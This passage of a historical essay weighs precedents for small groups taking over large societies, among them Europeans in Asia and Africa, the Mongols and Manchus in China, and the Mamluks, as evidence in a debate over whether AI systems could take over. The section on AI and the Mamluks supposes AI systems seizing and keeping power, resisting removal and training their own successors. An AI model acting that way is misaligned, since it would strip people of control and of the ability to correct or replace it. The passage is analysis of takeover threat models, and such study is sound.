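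Parker agrees that Europeans had little success inland in Asia before the eighteenth century, so he and Sharman disagree more about the causes than the events. The siege of Zeelandia provides evidence for both views. In *Lost Colony* (2011), Andrade finds that Koxinga's soldiers were at least as well drilled as the Dutch and had excellent cannons, which supports Sharman. But Koxinga lost many men in his first attempt to storm the fort, and he made much better progress after a deserter from the garrison advised him on how to attack it. Dutch ships could also sail closer to the wind than Chinese ones. Andrade concludes that European forts and ships gave a real advantage, but not enough to beat a well-led army many times the size of the garrison.

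The economic historian Philip Hoffman tries to explain where such advantages came from. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he describes war between two rulers as a contest for a prize of value *P*, such as territory or glory. A ruler who wants to compete must first pay a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and navy, and then decide how many soldiers, ships and guns to add. The cost of each addition is *c*₁ for the first ruler and *c*₂ for the second, and includes the political trouble that heavy taxes cause. Each ruler's chance of winning equals their share of the combined forces. If both choose the best amount to spend, the first ruler will fight only if

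*P* ÷ (1 + *c*₁/*c*₂)² ≥ *b*

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 20. If the two rulers can raise forces at the same cost, the left-hand side is 25 for both, so both fight. If forces cost the first ruler twice as much as the second, it falls to about 11 for the first ruler, who stays out. The other ruler then has nobody to fight and little reason to develop better weapons.

Hoffman thinks that armies learn mostly by fighting, and that conditions in western Europe let them learn for centuries. The region had many rulers of similar strength, who taxed heavily and fought one another with guns. China was usually so much stronger than its neighbours that few challenged it. Its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, and early guns were not much use against them. Indian rulers fought constantly, but in Hoffman's view they found it harder to raise money.

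In this account the European lead grows slowly, which fits the evidence better than a decisive advantage in 1500 would. Andrade similarly thinks Chinese and European armies were roughly equal until about 1700, and that China fell badly behind during a long peace that began in the mid-eighteenth century. For the argument from conquest, this means Afonso's modest advantage was enough to win and keep ports, but not to take over the states behind them. Kokotajlo replied to a similar objection from Matthew Barnett that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. That is a fair point about Malacca, but it does not apply to Goa, because Bijapur remained a major power after losing that port.

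### Disease in tropical Africa

Disease mostly killed the people whom Europeans were invading in the Americas, but in tropical Africa it mostly killed the Europeans. According to nineteenth-century army records collected in Philip Curtin's *Death by Migration* (1989), British soldiers in Sierra Leone died at a rate of 483 per thousand each year between 1817 and 1836, compared with about 15 per thousand for soldiers stationed in Britain. On the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, the rate in the 1820s was 668 per thousand. African soldiers who served with the British in Sierra Leone died at a rate of about 30 per thousand. Malaria and yellow fever caused most of the difference, because people who had grown up in the region had usually acquired some resistance.

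Francisco Barreto's expedition shows how disease could ruin an invasion. Barreto, a former governor of Portuguese India, left Lisbon in 1569 with about a thousand men to seize the gold mines of Mutapa, a kingdom south of the Zambezi River. He won his battles along the river, but fever killed most of his men and disease killed their horses. The Portuguese suspected poison and massacred the Muslim traders at Sena, a town on the river. Barreto died there in 1573. His successor reached some of the goldfields by another route, found the gold hard to extract, and left.

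Barnett cited Africa as evidence that Europeans needed disease on their side. Kokotajlo answered that if disease kept Europeans out of Africa, this helped his argument, because their failure there would not show that their advantages in weapons and cunning were too small. He is right about Barreto, who beat the armies he met.

Some African armies also defeated Europeans in battle. In 1670 the small state of Soyo, near the mouth of the Congo, destroyed a Portuguese army that had marched north from Angola. In Mutapa the Portuguese did better for a while after Barreto, and in 1629 they put a ruler of their choice on the throne. But in 1693 Changamire Dombo, the leader of the rival Rozvi state, drove them off the high plateau where most of the gold was. In 1824 the Asante, who ruled much of modern Ghana, defeated a British force and killed its commander, Governor Sir Charles MacCarthy. Disease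 weakened European forces and limited how many men they could send, so it is often impossible to say whether a healthy European army would have won.

Europeans conquered most of Africa only after 1880, and historians disagree about how much quinine, a drug from the bark of the South American cinchona tree, helped them do it. Daniel Headrick argues in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that it was important. In 1841 a British expedition up the River Niger lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 William Baikie led another expedition up the river and gave the crew quinine every day to prevent fever, and nobody died.

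William Cohen argued in a 1983 article, *Malaria and French Imperialism*, that quinine does not explain the French conquests. French army doctors often gave too little quinine or gave it too late, and death rates stayed high. French commanders got around the problem by relying on African soldiers. When France invaded Madagascar in 1895 with a largely European army, disease killed more than 5,000 of its soldiers and combat killed fewer than 30, but France still took the island. Curtin's figures also show that death rates had begun to fall for other reasons, such as cleaner water. Quinine probably made conquest much easier, but it does not seem to have been strictly necessary.

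### India and Africa after 1750

The East India Company's fortunes changed at Plassey, in Bengal, in June 1757. Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, two thirds of them Indian, and faced an army of perhaps 50,000 under the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah. Fewer than 30 of the company's men died. Clive had already agreed with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, to make him nawab, and Mir Jafar kept a large part of the army out of the fighting. Bengali bankers supported the plot. If the company had stopped there, Plassey would mostly show that a small force can decide the outcome of somebody else's coup.

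In 1764, at Buxar, some 7,000 of the company's troops beat a much larger army that three Indian rulers had brought together. The Mughal emperor then gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which had about 20 million people. It used the money to hire more Indian soldiers. The southern state of Mysore destroyed one of the company's armies at Pollilur in 1780, but by 1818 the company was the strongest power in India.

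Plassey is the best case outside the Americas for the argument from conquest. Employees of a trading company, with a small number of European soldiers, took over one of the richest regions in the world, largely by paying local people to fight for them. But the Mughal empire that had humiliated the company in 1690 broke up after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and an Iranian army sacked Delhi in 1739, so Clive was fighting a province of a failing empire. The company had also spent a century and a half in India learning which local people it could rely on, so Plassey doesn't support Kokotajlo's third lesson, that conquerors could start out knowing very little.

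The partition of Africa was much faster. Europeans controlled roughly a tenth of the continent in the 1870s and about nine tenths by 1914, when Ethiopia and Liberia were the only clearly independent states. But by then Europeans had far better weapons. At Omdurman, in Sudan, in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 11,000 men in a morning and lost around 50. Victories won with such a large advantage do not support Kokotajlo's claim about small ones.

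Where the gap in weapons was smaller, Africans could still win. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had bought modern rifles and artillery from several European countries, including Italy. In 1896, his army of perhaps 100,000 men destroyed an Italian army of about 17,000 at Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year.

### Japan after 1853

Japan's rulers expelled the Portuguese in 1639, executed most members of an embassy that came from Macau the next year to ask them to reconsider, and confined the Dutch to a small island at Nagasaki. By the time Commodore Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853, Japan was far behind in weapons. Perry returned with a larger fleet in 1854 and got a treaty that opened two ports. Later treaties let foreigners live under their own laws and limited Japan's taxes on imports.

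Japan gave in to threats without losing its independence, and nobody tried to conquer it. British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, and ships from four countries destroyed the forts at Shimonoseki the following year, but both attacks had limited aims. Reformers overthrew the government in 1868 and began copying Western industry and armed forces. Japan ended foreigners' legal privileges in 1899 and defeated Russia in 1905.

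Japan should not be listed as a failure in a count of attempted conquests, because there was no attempt. It belongs in a count of contact episodes, with temporary coercion as the outcome, and leaving it out of that count would make a large gap in technology look more dangerous than it was. But Japan may have escaped conquest as much because of its visitors' circumstances as its own. The Americans mainly wanted trade, supplies and safe treatment for shipwrecked sailors, and Britain was busy in India and China.

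### Were the stalemates failures or early stages?

Anyone who looks only at events up to 1750 will conclude that strong states in Africa and Asia could usually keep Europeans out. The table shows how this conclusion changes with the cutoff date.

| Place | 1700 | 1914 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | European trading posts and Goa | British rule over nearly all of it, directly or through local princes | Independent |
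| Tropical Africa | Coastal forts, with Portuguese colonies in Angola and on the Zambezi | European rule almost everywhere | Independent almost everywhere |
| China | Macau, with Chinese permission | Independent, but with foreign enclaves in many ports | Independent, except for Hong Kong and Macau |
| Japan | One Dutch trading post | Independent, with an empire of its own | Independent |

Which of these dates is right depends on the question. A test of whether Afonso's generation could conquer large states should stop in the sixteenth century, when the people who made the plans were still alive. Judging whether a society can safely tolerate a weak outsider on its coast requires a much longer period, and India's experience is alarming. Aurangzeb had beaten the company and could probably have expelled it for good, but he took a fine instead. Within 75 years the company was collecting taxes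 in territory he had ruled.

Not every European fort was a first step towards an empire. An early failure counts as a stage in a later success only if it helped the later attempt. In Bengal it did, because the East India Company had kept its bases, trade and contacts. The link is much weaker in Africa, where the conquerors of the 1880s and 1890s had steamships, new rifles and better medicine, and often came from countries that had owned few of the old forts. Portugal reached India before its European rivals but never got far beyond the coast. Counting other countries' failures as part of Britain's success means treating "Europeans" as a single actor over four centuries.

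Even on the most generous reading, these conquests were slow. About 250 years passed between Vasco da Gama's first voyage to India in 1498 and the battle of Plassey. Kokotajlo came close to accepting this in his discussion with Dominik Lukeš. He suggested that if the Aztecs had watched the Spanish conquer the Caribbean, they would probably have crushed Cortés and several larger invasions after him. He thought the conquest of Mexico would then have taken hundreds of years, like that of India, "if it ever happened at all". The record in Africa and Asia fits that guess fairly well. The speed that makes the Spanish victories such striking precedents seems to have depended heavily on victims who had never dealt with Europeans before.

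## Were the Mongol and Manchu rulers of China absorbed by those they conquered?

Northern neighbours conquered the whole of China twice. Kublai Khan's Mongols completed their conquest in 1279 and ruled as the Yuan dynasty until 1368. The Manchus, who came from beyond the north-eastern end of the Great Wall, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled as the Qing dynasty until 1912. Chinese states had traded with and fought both peoples or their ancestors for centuries, so they knew them far better than the Aztecs knew the Spaniards, and neither conquest was a contact episode. The conquests matter to the dispute over precedents because, according to an old theory, China absorbed both conquerors, who came to live and govern like the people they had defeated.

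### The argument over sinicization

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, said he had heard of the Chinese changing barbarians but never of barbarians changing the Chinese. Historians call this kind of absorption sinicization. In *Beyond National History*, the historian Evelyn Rawski (2012) traces the modern form of the idea to early twentieth-century scholars who set out to write a history for the new Chinese nation. Rulers from outside the Han Chinese majority had governed the Chinese heartland for more than half of its recorded history, and sinicization let these scholars fit those periods into a single national story.

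Karl Wittfogel and Feng Chia-sheng challenged the view that China absorbed its conquerors in *History of Chinese Society: Liao* (1949), a study of the Khitans, who ruled part of northern China from the tenth century to the twelfth. They introduced the term "conquest dynasty" for the Khitan Liao, the Jurchen Jin, the Yuan and the Qing. In their view, conquerors and Chinese influenced each other but remained distinct, and the conquerors could be fully absorbed only after they had lost power. Mary Wright disagreed in 1957, writing that by the middle of the nineteenth century the Manchus had become "virtually indistinguishable" from the Chinese.

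The historian Ping-ti Ho gave the theory its best-known defence in a 1967 paper. He argued that the Manchu court deliberately adopted Chinese ways, above all a strict form of Confucianism, and so won the loyalty of educated Chinese. When the mostly Chinese Taiping rebels nearly destroyed the dynasty in the 1850s, Chinese scholars raised the armies that saved it.

Rawski answered him in 1996 in *Reenvisioning the Qing*, her presidential address to the Association for Asian Studies. She argued that the Qing succeeded largely because of their ties with the Mongols, Tibetans and other peoples of Inner Asia, whom earlier Chinese dynasties had struggled to control. In a 1998 book, she attributed the dynasty's long rule to a synthesis of Manchu leadership and Chinese policies. Ho (1998), in *In Defense of Sinicization*, accused her of setting up "a false dichotomy between being Manchu and becoming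 Chinese". A Manchu emperor could, for example, patronise Tibetan monks and still run China on Chinese principles.

Two other historians argued that Manchu identity lasted, though they disagreed about when it began. Pamela Crossley, in *Orphan Warriors* (1990), followed three generations of one family through the garrisons of the Yangzi delta. She concluded that its members came to think of themselves as an ethnic group only in the late nineteenth century, after Taiping rebels massacred Manchus and Chinese nationalists began to denounce them. Mark Elliott, in *The Manchu Way* (2001), argued that Manchu identity existed much earlier and influenced Qing policy throughout the dynasty.

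Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use different evidence. Ho looks at what the conquerors read, wrote and believed, and at the institutions they governed through. He points out that the Jurchens invented their own script in the twelfth century but never produced a literature that could compete with Chinese literature. He also quotes Joseph Fletcher, an expert on the Manchu language, who thought that attempts to create a great Manchu literature "had ended in failure". Rawski and Elliott look at who held power, where the conquerors lived, whom they could marry, and what they wrote in Manchu when they were not writing for Chinese officials.

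Some evidence fits both accounts. Rawski reports that publishers produced more than 2,100 Manchu titles and editions during the dynasty, which shows that the language was in real use. But nearly half also contained the Chinese text, and Manchu literature consisted mainly of administrative documents and translations from Chinese. Rawski and Ho cite the same 1994 volume of the *Cambridge History of China* against each other. Its editors, Herbert Franke and Denis Twitchett, wrote in their introduction that the conquest dynasties had kept themselves apart and governed different peoples by different laws. Franke's chapter on the Jurchens, however, describes a rustic tribal people whose state came to see itself as fully Chinese in less than a century.

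Neither theory is easy to refute. Ho says Chinese culture changed as it absorbed outsiders, and describes Chinese people in the Tang dynasty (618–907) taking up Central Asian music, food and clothes. If sinicization includes Chinese people becoming more like foreigners, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Elliott's view has the opposite weakness. If someone who speaks only Chinese and reads only Chinese books is still a Manchu because of a pension and a family register, absorption could go very far without ever counting as complete.

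The debate is also political. Millward (2023), in *Sinicisation, the Tribute System and Dynasties*, criticises how the concept of sinicisation supports present-day Chinese policy, and quotes a 2019 official statement that describes Chinese history as the merging of all its peoples into one nation. By contrast, Wong (2021), in *Zhong Han's Critique of the New Qing History*, praises a Chinese scholar's rebuttal of Rawski, Crossley, Elliott and two other Americans. That a government favours the theory is a reason to look at each dynasty separately, though it doesn't make the theory false.

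### The Yuan, who left

The Mongols are a poor example of absorption. Their government ranked its subjects in four groups: Mongols, people from Central and western Asia, northern Chinese (a group that also included Khitans, Jurchens and Koreans), and finally the southern Chinese, who had held out longest. A person's group affected which offices they could hold, whether they could own weapons and how the courts would punish them. A Mongol who killed a Chinese man in a drunken quarrel might only have to pay for the burial and serve on a military campaign, while a Chinese man who killed a Mongol faced death. Historians doubt that any single law created this system, and officials applied it unevenly. Some southern landowners stayed very rich, and some poor Mongols sold their children into slavery. But the ranking kept the Chinese out of most of the highest posts.

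Earlier dynasties had chosen many officials by examining candidates on the Confucian classics, which brought Chinese culture directly into government. The Mongols tested scholars once in northern China in the 1230s and then held no regular examinations until 1315. Over the next half-century they passed 1,139 candidates in 16 rounds, or about 71 a round, whereas the earlier Song dynasty had often passed several hundred at a time. Each of the four groups could receive up to 25 places in a round, so southerners had the same quota as Mongols even though southerners made up most of the population. The Mongols also took an easier exam.

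Some later Yuan emperors wrote Chinese and practised calligraphy, but the court's adoption of Chinese ways was reversible. In 1335 the chancellor Bayan cancelled the civil service examinations, and he is said to have proposed killing everyone with one of the five most common Chinese surnames. The emperor refused, and the examinations resumed after Bayan fell from power in 1340.

When a rebel army approached Beijing in 1368, the last Yuan emperor fled north with his court. His successors went on claiming the title in Mongolia, where they still had their own language, homeland and followers. Many Mongols stayed behind in China, and the new Ming dynasty banned them from marrying each other so that they would marry Chinese. Most of their descendants eventually became Chinese. This fits Wittfogel and Feng's view well, since these Mongols were absorbed after they had stopped ruling.

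### The Qing, who stayed

The Manchus seem much more likely to have been absorbed, because there were so few of them and they stayed for so long. A count from 1648 lists about 55,000 adult Manchu men in the banners, the hereditary military divisions to which all Manchus belonged. With their families they may have numbered 200,000 to 400,000, less than 0.5% of a population of well over 100 million.

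The Manchus could not have won alone. Their banner armies also included Mongols and many Chinese, and in 1644 the Chinese general Wu Sangui let them through the Great Wall to fight the rebels who had just taken Beijing. Other Chinese commanders then conquered much of the south for them. The conquest therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small group can take over a huge society with local help. It does not support the claim that conquerors can start out ignorant, because the Manchus had spent decades fighting Ming armies, employing Chinese advisers and copying Chinese institutions.

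The Qing tried hard to keep the banners separate. They cleared ordinary Chinese residents out of Beijing's inner city and gave it to banner families. In the provinces, bannermen and their families lived in about twenty garrisons, often behind walls of their own. The state paid them in silver and grain and barred them from most other work. Until 1902, it forbade banner women to marry Chinese men from outside the banners.

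The Manchus also forced part of their culture on the Chinese. In July 1645 the regent, Dorgon, gave Chinese men ten days to shave the front of their heads and wear the rest of their hair in a Manchu braid, or be executed. Many Chinese considered cutting their hair an insult to their parents, and several cities that had already surrendered rose in revolt. Jiangyin, near the Yangzi, held out for about eighty days, and Qing troops slaughtered its people when it fell. Chinese men wore the braid for more than 260 years.

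Even so, the Manchus gradually lost their language. Rawski mentions manuscripts that spelled out Chinese novels in Manchu letters, so that someone could read them aloud to bannermen who understood spoken Chinese but couldn't read it. By the nineteenth century most bannermen in Beijing and the provincial garrisons spoke Chinese as their first language. In language, then, the Manchus had largely been absorbed.

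The Manchus kept their power much longer. Each of the six central ministries had one Manchu head and one Chinese head, which gave a tiny minority half of these posts. When the dynasty appointed its first cabinet in May 1911, only four of the thirteen members were Han Chinese. The revolution began that October. In Xi'an, the rebels attacked the Manchu quarter and killed perhaps half of its 20,000 residents. They could recognise Manchus by their address, accent, and the women's unbound feet. Wright was therefore wrong if she meant that nobody could tell the two peoples apart, though she had a stronger case about the beliefs of senior officials.

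### The destruction of the Dzungars

People who describe the Qing as absorbed often have in mind the Qianlong emperor, who reigned from 1735 to 1796, collected Chinese art and put his name to more than 40,000 Chinese poems. He also ordered the destruction of the Dzungars, a western Mongol people whose state covered the north of what is now Xinjiang. Qing armies occupied the state in 1755, taking advantage of a succession struggle. When Amursana, a Dzungar prince who had helped them, rebelled later that year, Qianlong ordered his generals to show no mercy, to kill the able-bodied men and to give the women and children to other peoples as slaves.

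The usual estimate of what happened to the Dzungars comes from Wei Yuan, a Chinese scholar writing in 1842. He thought smallpox had killed 40 per cent of them, Qing troops had killed another 30 per cent, and 20 per cent had fled to Russia or the Kazakhs. Peter Perdue, in *China Marches West* (2005), puts the population beforehand at about 600,000. If both figures are right, the army killed around 180,000 people, but Wei Yuan was writing more than eighty years later and his percentages can only be rough. Perdue has no doubt that the killing was deliberate. The Qing then brought in settlers from several other peoples to farm and guard the empty land.

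The campaign against the Dzungars came more than a century after the Manchus took Beijing. Chinese learning may have shaped the emperor's tastes, but it did not restrain him. It would be unfair to blame that learning for the campaign, which owed at least as much to the long rivalry between Manchus and Mongols on the steppe. Ho and Rawski both credit the Manchus with building a vast multi-ethnic empire, and Ho's list of its peoples includes the Dzungars.

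### Conquerors who spread their own culture

Iran offers a clearer case of absorption than China. Mongol armies devastated Iran's eastern cities around 1220, and in 1258 Kublai's brother Hülegü sacked Baghdad and had the caliph killed. Thirty-seven years later, Hülegü's great-grandson Ghazan took the throne as a Muslim and made Islam the official religion. Persian ministers ran much of his government. The dynasty collapsed after 1335, and most of the Mongols who remained merged into the Turkic-speaking Muslim population.

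Other small groups of conquerors instead spread their own culture to the people they ruled. The Arabs who took Egypt between 639 and 642 began with a few thousand soldiers and, like the Manchus, lived in a garrison town of their own. They relied at first on Christian officials who worked in Greek and Coptic. In about 706 the government switched to Arabic, and over the following centuries most Egyptians adopted the conquerors' language and religion. In Iran, which Arabs also conquered, most people eventually became Muslims but went on speaking Persian.

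In the eleventh century, most people in Anatolia, now the Asian part of Turkey, were Christians, and the main languages were Greek and Armenian. Turkish groups moved in after defeating the Byzantine army at Manzikert in 1071. By the sixteenth century the population was overwhelmingly Muslim, and most people spoke Turkish. Today's Turks descend mostly from people who already lived in the region, so much of this change came from conversion. Speros Vryonis's *The Decline of Medieval Hellenism in Asia Minor* (1971) emphasises repeated wars and nomadic raids, which drove many Christians away and ruined the churches that had held their communities together.

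Spanish America also took on the conquerors' religion and, in most places, their language. Epidemics killed most of the indigenous population within a century, and about 250,000 Spaniards crossed the Atlantic before 1600. Paraguay is a partial exception. Few Spaniards settled there, many of them had children with Guaraní women, and most Paraguayans still speak Guaraní.

### Why some conquerors were absorbed

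These examples are not a random sample, so they can suggest causes of absorption but cannot show how often it happens. Being a small minority seems to make absorption more likely, since a minority has to learn the majority's language to do business with it. But the first Arabs in Egypt were also a small minority, and they were not absorbed. Larger minorities can be absorbed too. Ho guesses that northern China in the fourth century may have had one non-Chinese person for every five Chinese, and the descendants of those newcomers still became Chinese.

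Dependence on local officials is probably more important. The Manchus and the Mongols of Iran took over countries with experienced bureaucracies, and neither had a large class of administrators of its own. The officials taught their rulers how to collect taxes, what a good king should do, and which books to admire. The Arabs in Egypt needed local officials just as badly at the start, but they had their own written language and a new religion, and their rulers in a capital elsewhere could insist on both. Spain had the same advantages and a steady supply of settlers, priests and lawyers.

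Intermarriage can help preserve the culture of the conquered or enlarge the community of the conquerors. In Paraguay it helped preserve the local language, because mothers passed it on. Islamic law allowed Muslim men to marry Christian women but treated the children as Muslims, and it barred Muslim women from marrying Christian men. Marriages between conquerors and conquered therefore steadily enlarged the conquerors' community. The Manchus restricted intermarriage and lost their language anyway, though the restrictions may have helped them stay a separate group.

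Time matters too. In the *Muqaddimah*, written in 1377, the North African historian Ibn Khaldun argues that people from harsh lands conquer richer peoples because of their *asabiyya*, the solidarity of a group whose members depend on each other to survive. Ruling then gradually destroys that solidarity. The first generation of conquerors stays tough and shares power. The second grows used to comfort while one family takes all the power. The third has forgotten the old way of life and needs hired soldiers for its defense. He allowed 40 years for each generation, so a dynasty should last about 120 years.

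The Mongols fit Ibn Khaldun's theory fairly well, since they ruled Iran for about 80 years and the whole of China for 89. The Qing fit it less well, lasting 268 years. The banners may have kept up some of the solidarity that he expected luxury to destroy, but the Qing also had Chinese armies to save them when the banners no longer could. His theory also does not predict that conquerors will always adopt local culture. Elsewhere in the same book, he says that defeated people imitate their conquerors' dress and customs because they assume the winners must have been superior, a pattern that fits Egypt better than China.

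Too much absorption could even bring a dynasty down. The Xianbei, a people from the northern steppe, ruled northern China as the Northern Wei. From 494, Emperor Xiaowen moved the capital south to Luoyang, banned the Xianbei language at court, gave his nobles Chinese surnames and encouraged them to marry into Chinese families. According to Ho, the court grew extravagant and neglected the Xianbei soldiers who guarded the northern frontier. They rebelled, and ten years of fighting ended the dynasty in 534. The Jurchen emperor Shizong may have feared something similar in the twelfth century when he complained that his soldiers spoke only Chinese. A ruler of a much larger conquered population has a practical reason to want an army that doesn't identify with that population, though historians have often read Shizong's complaint as ethnic pride.

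### Does absorption undo a takeover?

People who say that China "really" conquered its conquerors usually mean culturally. A takeover also involves power and lives, and the table has a separate score for each of the three.

| Place and conquerors | Who ruled | Who died | Whose culture lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Mongols | Mongols, for 89 years | Very many Chinese, especially in the north | Chinese |
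| China, Manchus | Manchus, for 268 years | Very many Chinese in the conquest | Mostly Chinese, with Manchu hair and dress until 1912 |
| Dzungar lands, Qing | The Qing, until 1912 | Most of the Dzungars | That of the settlers who replaced them |
| Iran, Mongols | Mongols, for about 80 years | Very many, above all in the eastern cities | Persian and Islamic |
| Egypt, Arabs | Arabs, then other Muslim dynasties | Probably a small share of the population | Arab and Islamic |
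| Anatolia, Turks | Turkish dynasties | Unknown, over centuries of war | Turkish and Islamic |
| Mexico, Spaniards | Spain, for 300 years | Most indigenous people within a century, mainly from disease | Mostly Spanish, with many indigenous survivals |

We can infer very little about the other two columns from the last one. The Mongols in Iran killed enormous numbers of people and left little of their culture behind, whereas the Arabs in Egypt killed relatively few and changed the country permanently. Absorption also came too late to help most of the victims. The people Ghazan's great-grandfather killed in Baghdad were already dead when Ghazan converted, and the people of Jiangyin had been dead for well over a century by the time most bannermen spoke Chinese.

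Conquerors who were absorbed still count as successes for the argument from conquest. The Manchus took lasting control of China against its people's wishes, whatever language their descendants spoke. If, as Ho argues, Confucian learning persuaded Chinese scholars to fight for the Qing in the 1850s, then sinicization helped the Manchus keep power.

The same point can be read more hopefully. By the 1850s many educated Chinese seem to have accepted the Qing as their legitimate government, so the dynasty may no longer have been ruling against their wishes. Absorption may make a takeover acceptable to later generations. But these educated Chinese had grown up under no other government, and the Manchus had spent two centuries punishing people who opposed their rule.

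### AI systems and the Mamluks

Matthew Barnett, who objected to Kokotajlo's neglect of smallpox and criticises the selective use of analogies about AI, expects advanced AI systems to be part of human society from the start. He expects them to learn from human writing, share many human concepts, and work alongside people who have chosen and inspected them. He presents this as a picture of where current trends lead rather than as an argument, and does not base it on the history of China. If he is right, AIs would be more like children raised in a culture than invaders who have to learn it, and human culture would be less likely to disappear after a takeover. But AIs could still keep power for themselves, as the Manchu emperors did while sharing most of their ministers' ideas about good government.

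In a half-joking essay, two other writers on AI offer the precedent of the Mamluks, newcomers whose masters had raised and trained them. For centuries, Muslim rulers had bought boys from the steppe, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers. "Mamluk" is Arabic for "owned". In Egypt, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand of them and housed them on an island in the Nile. The rules seemed to keep them from building up power, because their sons could not join the corps and their land went back to the state when they died. In 1250, shortly after the Mamluks had helped defeat a French crusade, al-Salih's son and heir threatened to remove their leaders. The Mamluks killed him, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

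The essay's most interesting comparison is between AI systems, which might one day train their own successors, and the Mamluks, who took charge of buying and training new Mamluks after their coup. Ibn Khaldun, who moved to Cairo in 1382 and served the Mamluks as a judge, thought this was why they had lasted. Each generation of recruits came fresh from the steppe, so the ruling class as a whole never had time to grow soft from comfort. The coup happened even though the Mamluks' education had given them their masters' religion and years of practice in obedience.

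The essay ends optimistically, with the Mamluks beating the Mongols in 1260, Cairo flourishing, and the failure of the Mamluks' training turning out to be good for civilization. But most Egyptians had not been in charge before 1250 either. The dynasty that the Mamluks overthrew was Kurdish in origin, so its subjects exchanged one foreign military elite for another. Their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if humanity as a whole lost power.

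The Mamluks are also a hand-picked case. People remember them because the slaves won. Other slave soldiers also turned on their masters. Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, and a former slave commander founded the Delhi sultanate in 1206. But the janissaries, whom the Ottoman sultans recruited as boys from Christian families and trained similarly, served the dynasty for more than four centuries. They deposed several sultans and killed one, but each time they put another member of the same family on the throne.

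## What do existing counts of wars and conquests show?

Political scientists and economists have tried to avoid hand-picking cases like the Mamluks by listing every war, or every country, that meets a written rule. None of them set out to count contact episodes, and most of their lists start around 1800. These lists are still the closest anyone has come to a base rate, but the results depend heavily on the rules for inclusion.

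### Wars between very unequal sides

The political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), collected 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was far stronger than the other. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of them. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war only if the stronger side was still at least five times as strong after the halving and the war caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

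The stronger side's success fell steadily over time. Arreguin-Toft gives the percentages in the table, and the numbers of victories follow from them.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 30 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 62 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 28 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 21 | 48.8% |

These rows add up to 141 victories in 198 wars. The other two wars are the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and the overall figure of 71.5 per cent is right only if both count as American victories. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and Patel mentioned them to Shulman as an example of a weak side that won.

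Arreguin-Toft argues that strategy matters more than strength. A side can fight directly, by trying to destroy the enemy's forces, or indirectly, by wearing down the enemy's will, as guerrillas do. According to an article for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, his data show that the stronger side won 76 per cent of wars when both sides took the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent when their approaches differed. This fits the Spanish record in the Americas, where the Aztecs fought pitched battles and lost, while the Chichimecs avoided them and held out for decades. But each side chose its strategy, and a people with mountains to hide in is more likely to choose guerrilla war and might have done well anyway.

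Many of the stronger sides' later defeats in the table came in wars of independence, such as the French defeat in Algeria, which France had conquered long before. The table therefore doesn't show that conquest became harder. MacDonald (2023) points out in *Civilized Barbarism* that Arreguin-Toft mixes colonial wars with civil wars and wars between states.

The weaker sides were also mostly defending their own land, whereas the argument from conquest is about weak attackers. T. V. Paul's *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994) studies six wars that the weaker side started. Japan's war against Russia in 1904 was the only clear victory for the attacker. Japan lost the war it began at Pearl Harbor, and Argentina lost the Falklands. China fought to a stalemate in Korea, Pakistan gained nothing in Kashmir in 1965, and Egypt did badly on the battlefield in 1973 but later recovered Sinai by treaty. Paul chose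 these wars because of who started them, so the selection didn't depend on who won. But six wars is a very small sample, and all the attackers were states with large armies and mostly limited aims.

### Colonial wars since 1816

The Correlates of War project, which has catalogued wars since the 1960s, keeps a separate list of wars that states fought outside their borders against opponents who were not recognised states. *Extra-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (Sarkees, 2023) lists 163 of these wars between 1816 and 2007. A war is included only if at least 1,000 combatants died in battle within twelve months. A state counts as a participant only if it sent 1,000 troops or lost 100 people in battle.

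Sarkees's codebook has seven codes for how a war ended but gives no total for each. Totals would be hard to interpret anyway, because they would combine two kinds of state victory. Victory in what the project calls an imperial war usually means that the state defeated an independent people and took their land, while victory in a colonial war means that it put down a revolt in a place it already ruled. Calculating a success rate for conquest would require separating the two. MacDonald quotes the compilers' complaint that "hardly any scholarship" has examined their list of wars.

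The list depends heavily on the rules for counting wars. The 1982 version had only 51 wars, partly because it counted only the state's battle deaths. It could therefore leave out a war that the state won with as few deaths as the Anglo-Egyptian force had at Omdurman. The current version counts deaths on both sides.

MacDonald combined this list with two others and added 18 wars from encyclopedias, for a total of 186 colonial wars between 1815 and 2003. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, the appendix that explains these choices, describes some of the wars missing from the older lists. One is the war of 1893–94 in which police and volunteers working for Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company overthrew the Ndebele king Lobengula, in what is now Zimbabwe. Another is the Royal Niger Company's campaign against Nupe and Ilorin, in what is now Nigeria. MacDonald can see no reason for leaving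 them out except that companies, rather than imperial troops, did most of the fighting. Such companies were probably the closest nineteenth-century equivalent of the conquistadors, who also financed their own expeditions. Both companies won, so omitting these wars understates how well small private ventures did.

The death threshold has the opposite effect. Of the dozen failed Spanish expeditions between 1509 and 1561, probably only Soto's would qualify under the Correlates of War rules, because too few people died in battle on the others. Mexico and Peru would both qualify easily, since the fighting there lasted long enough to kill many thousands.

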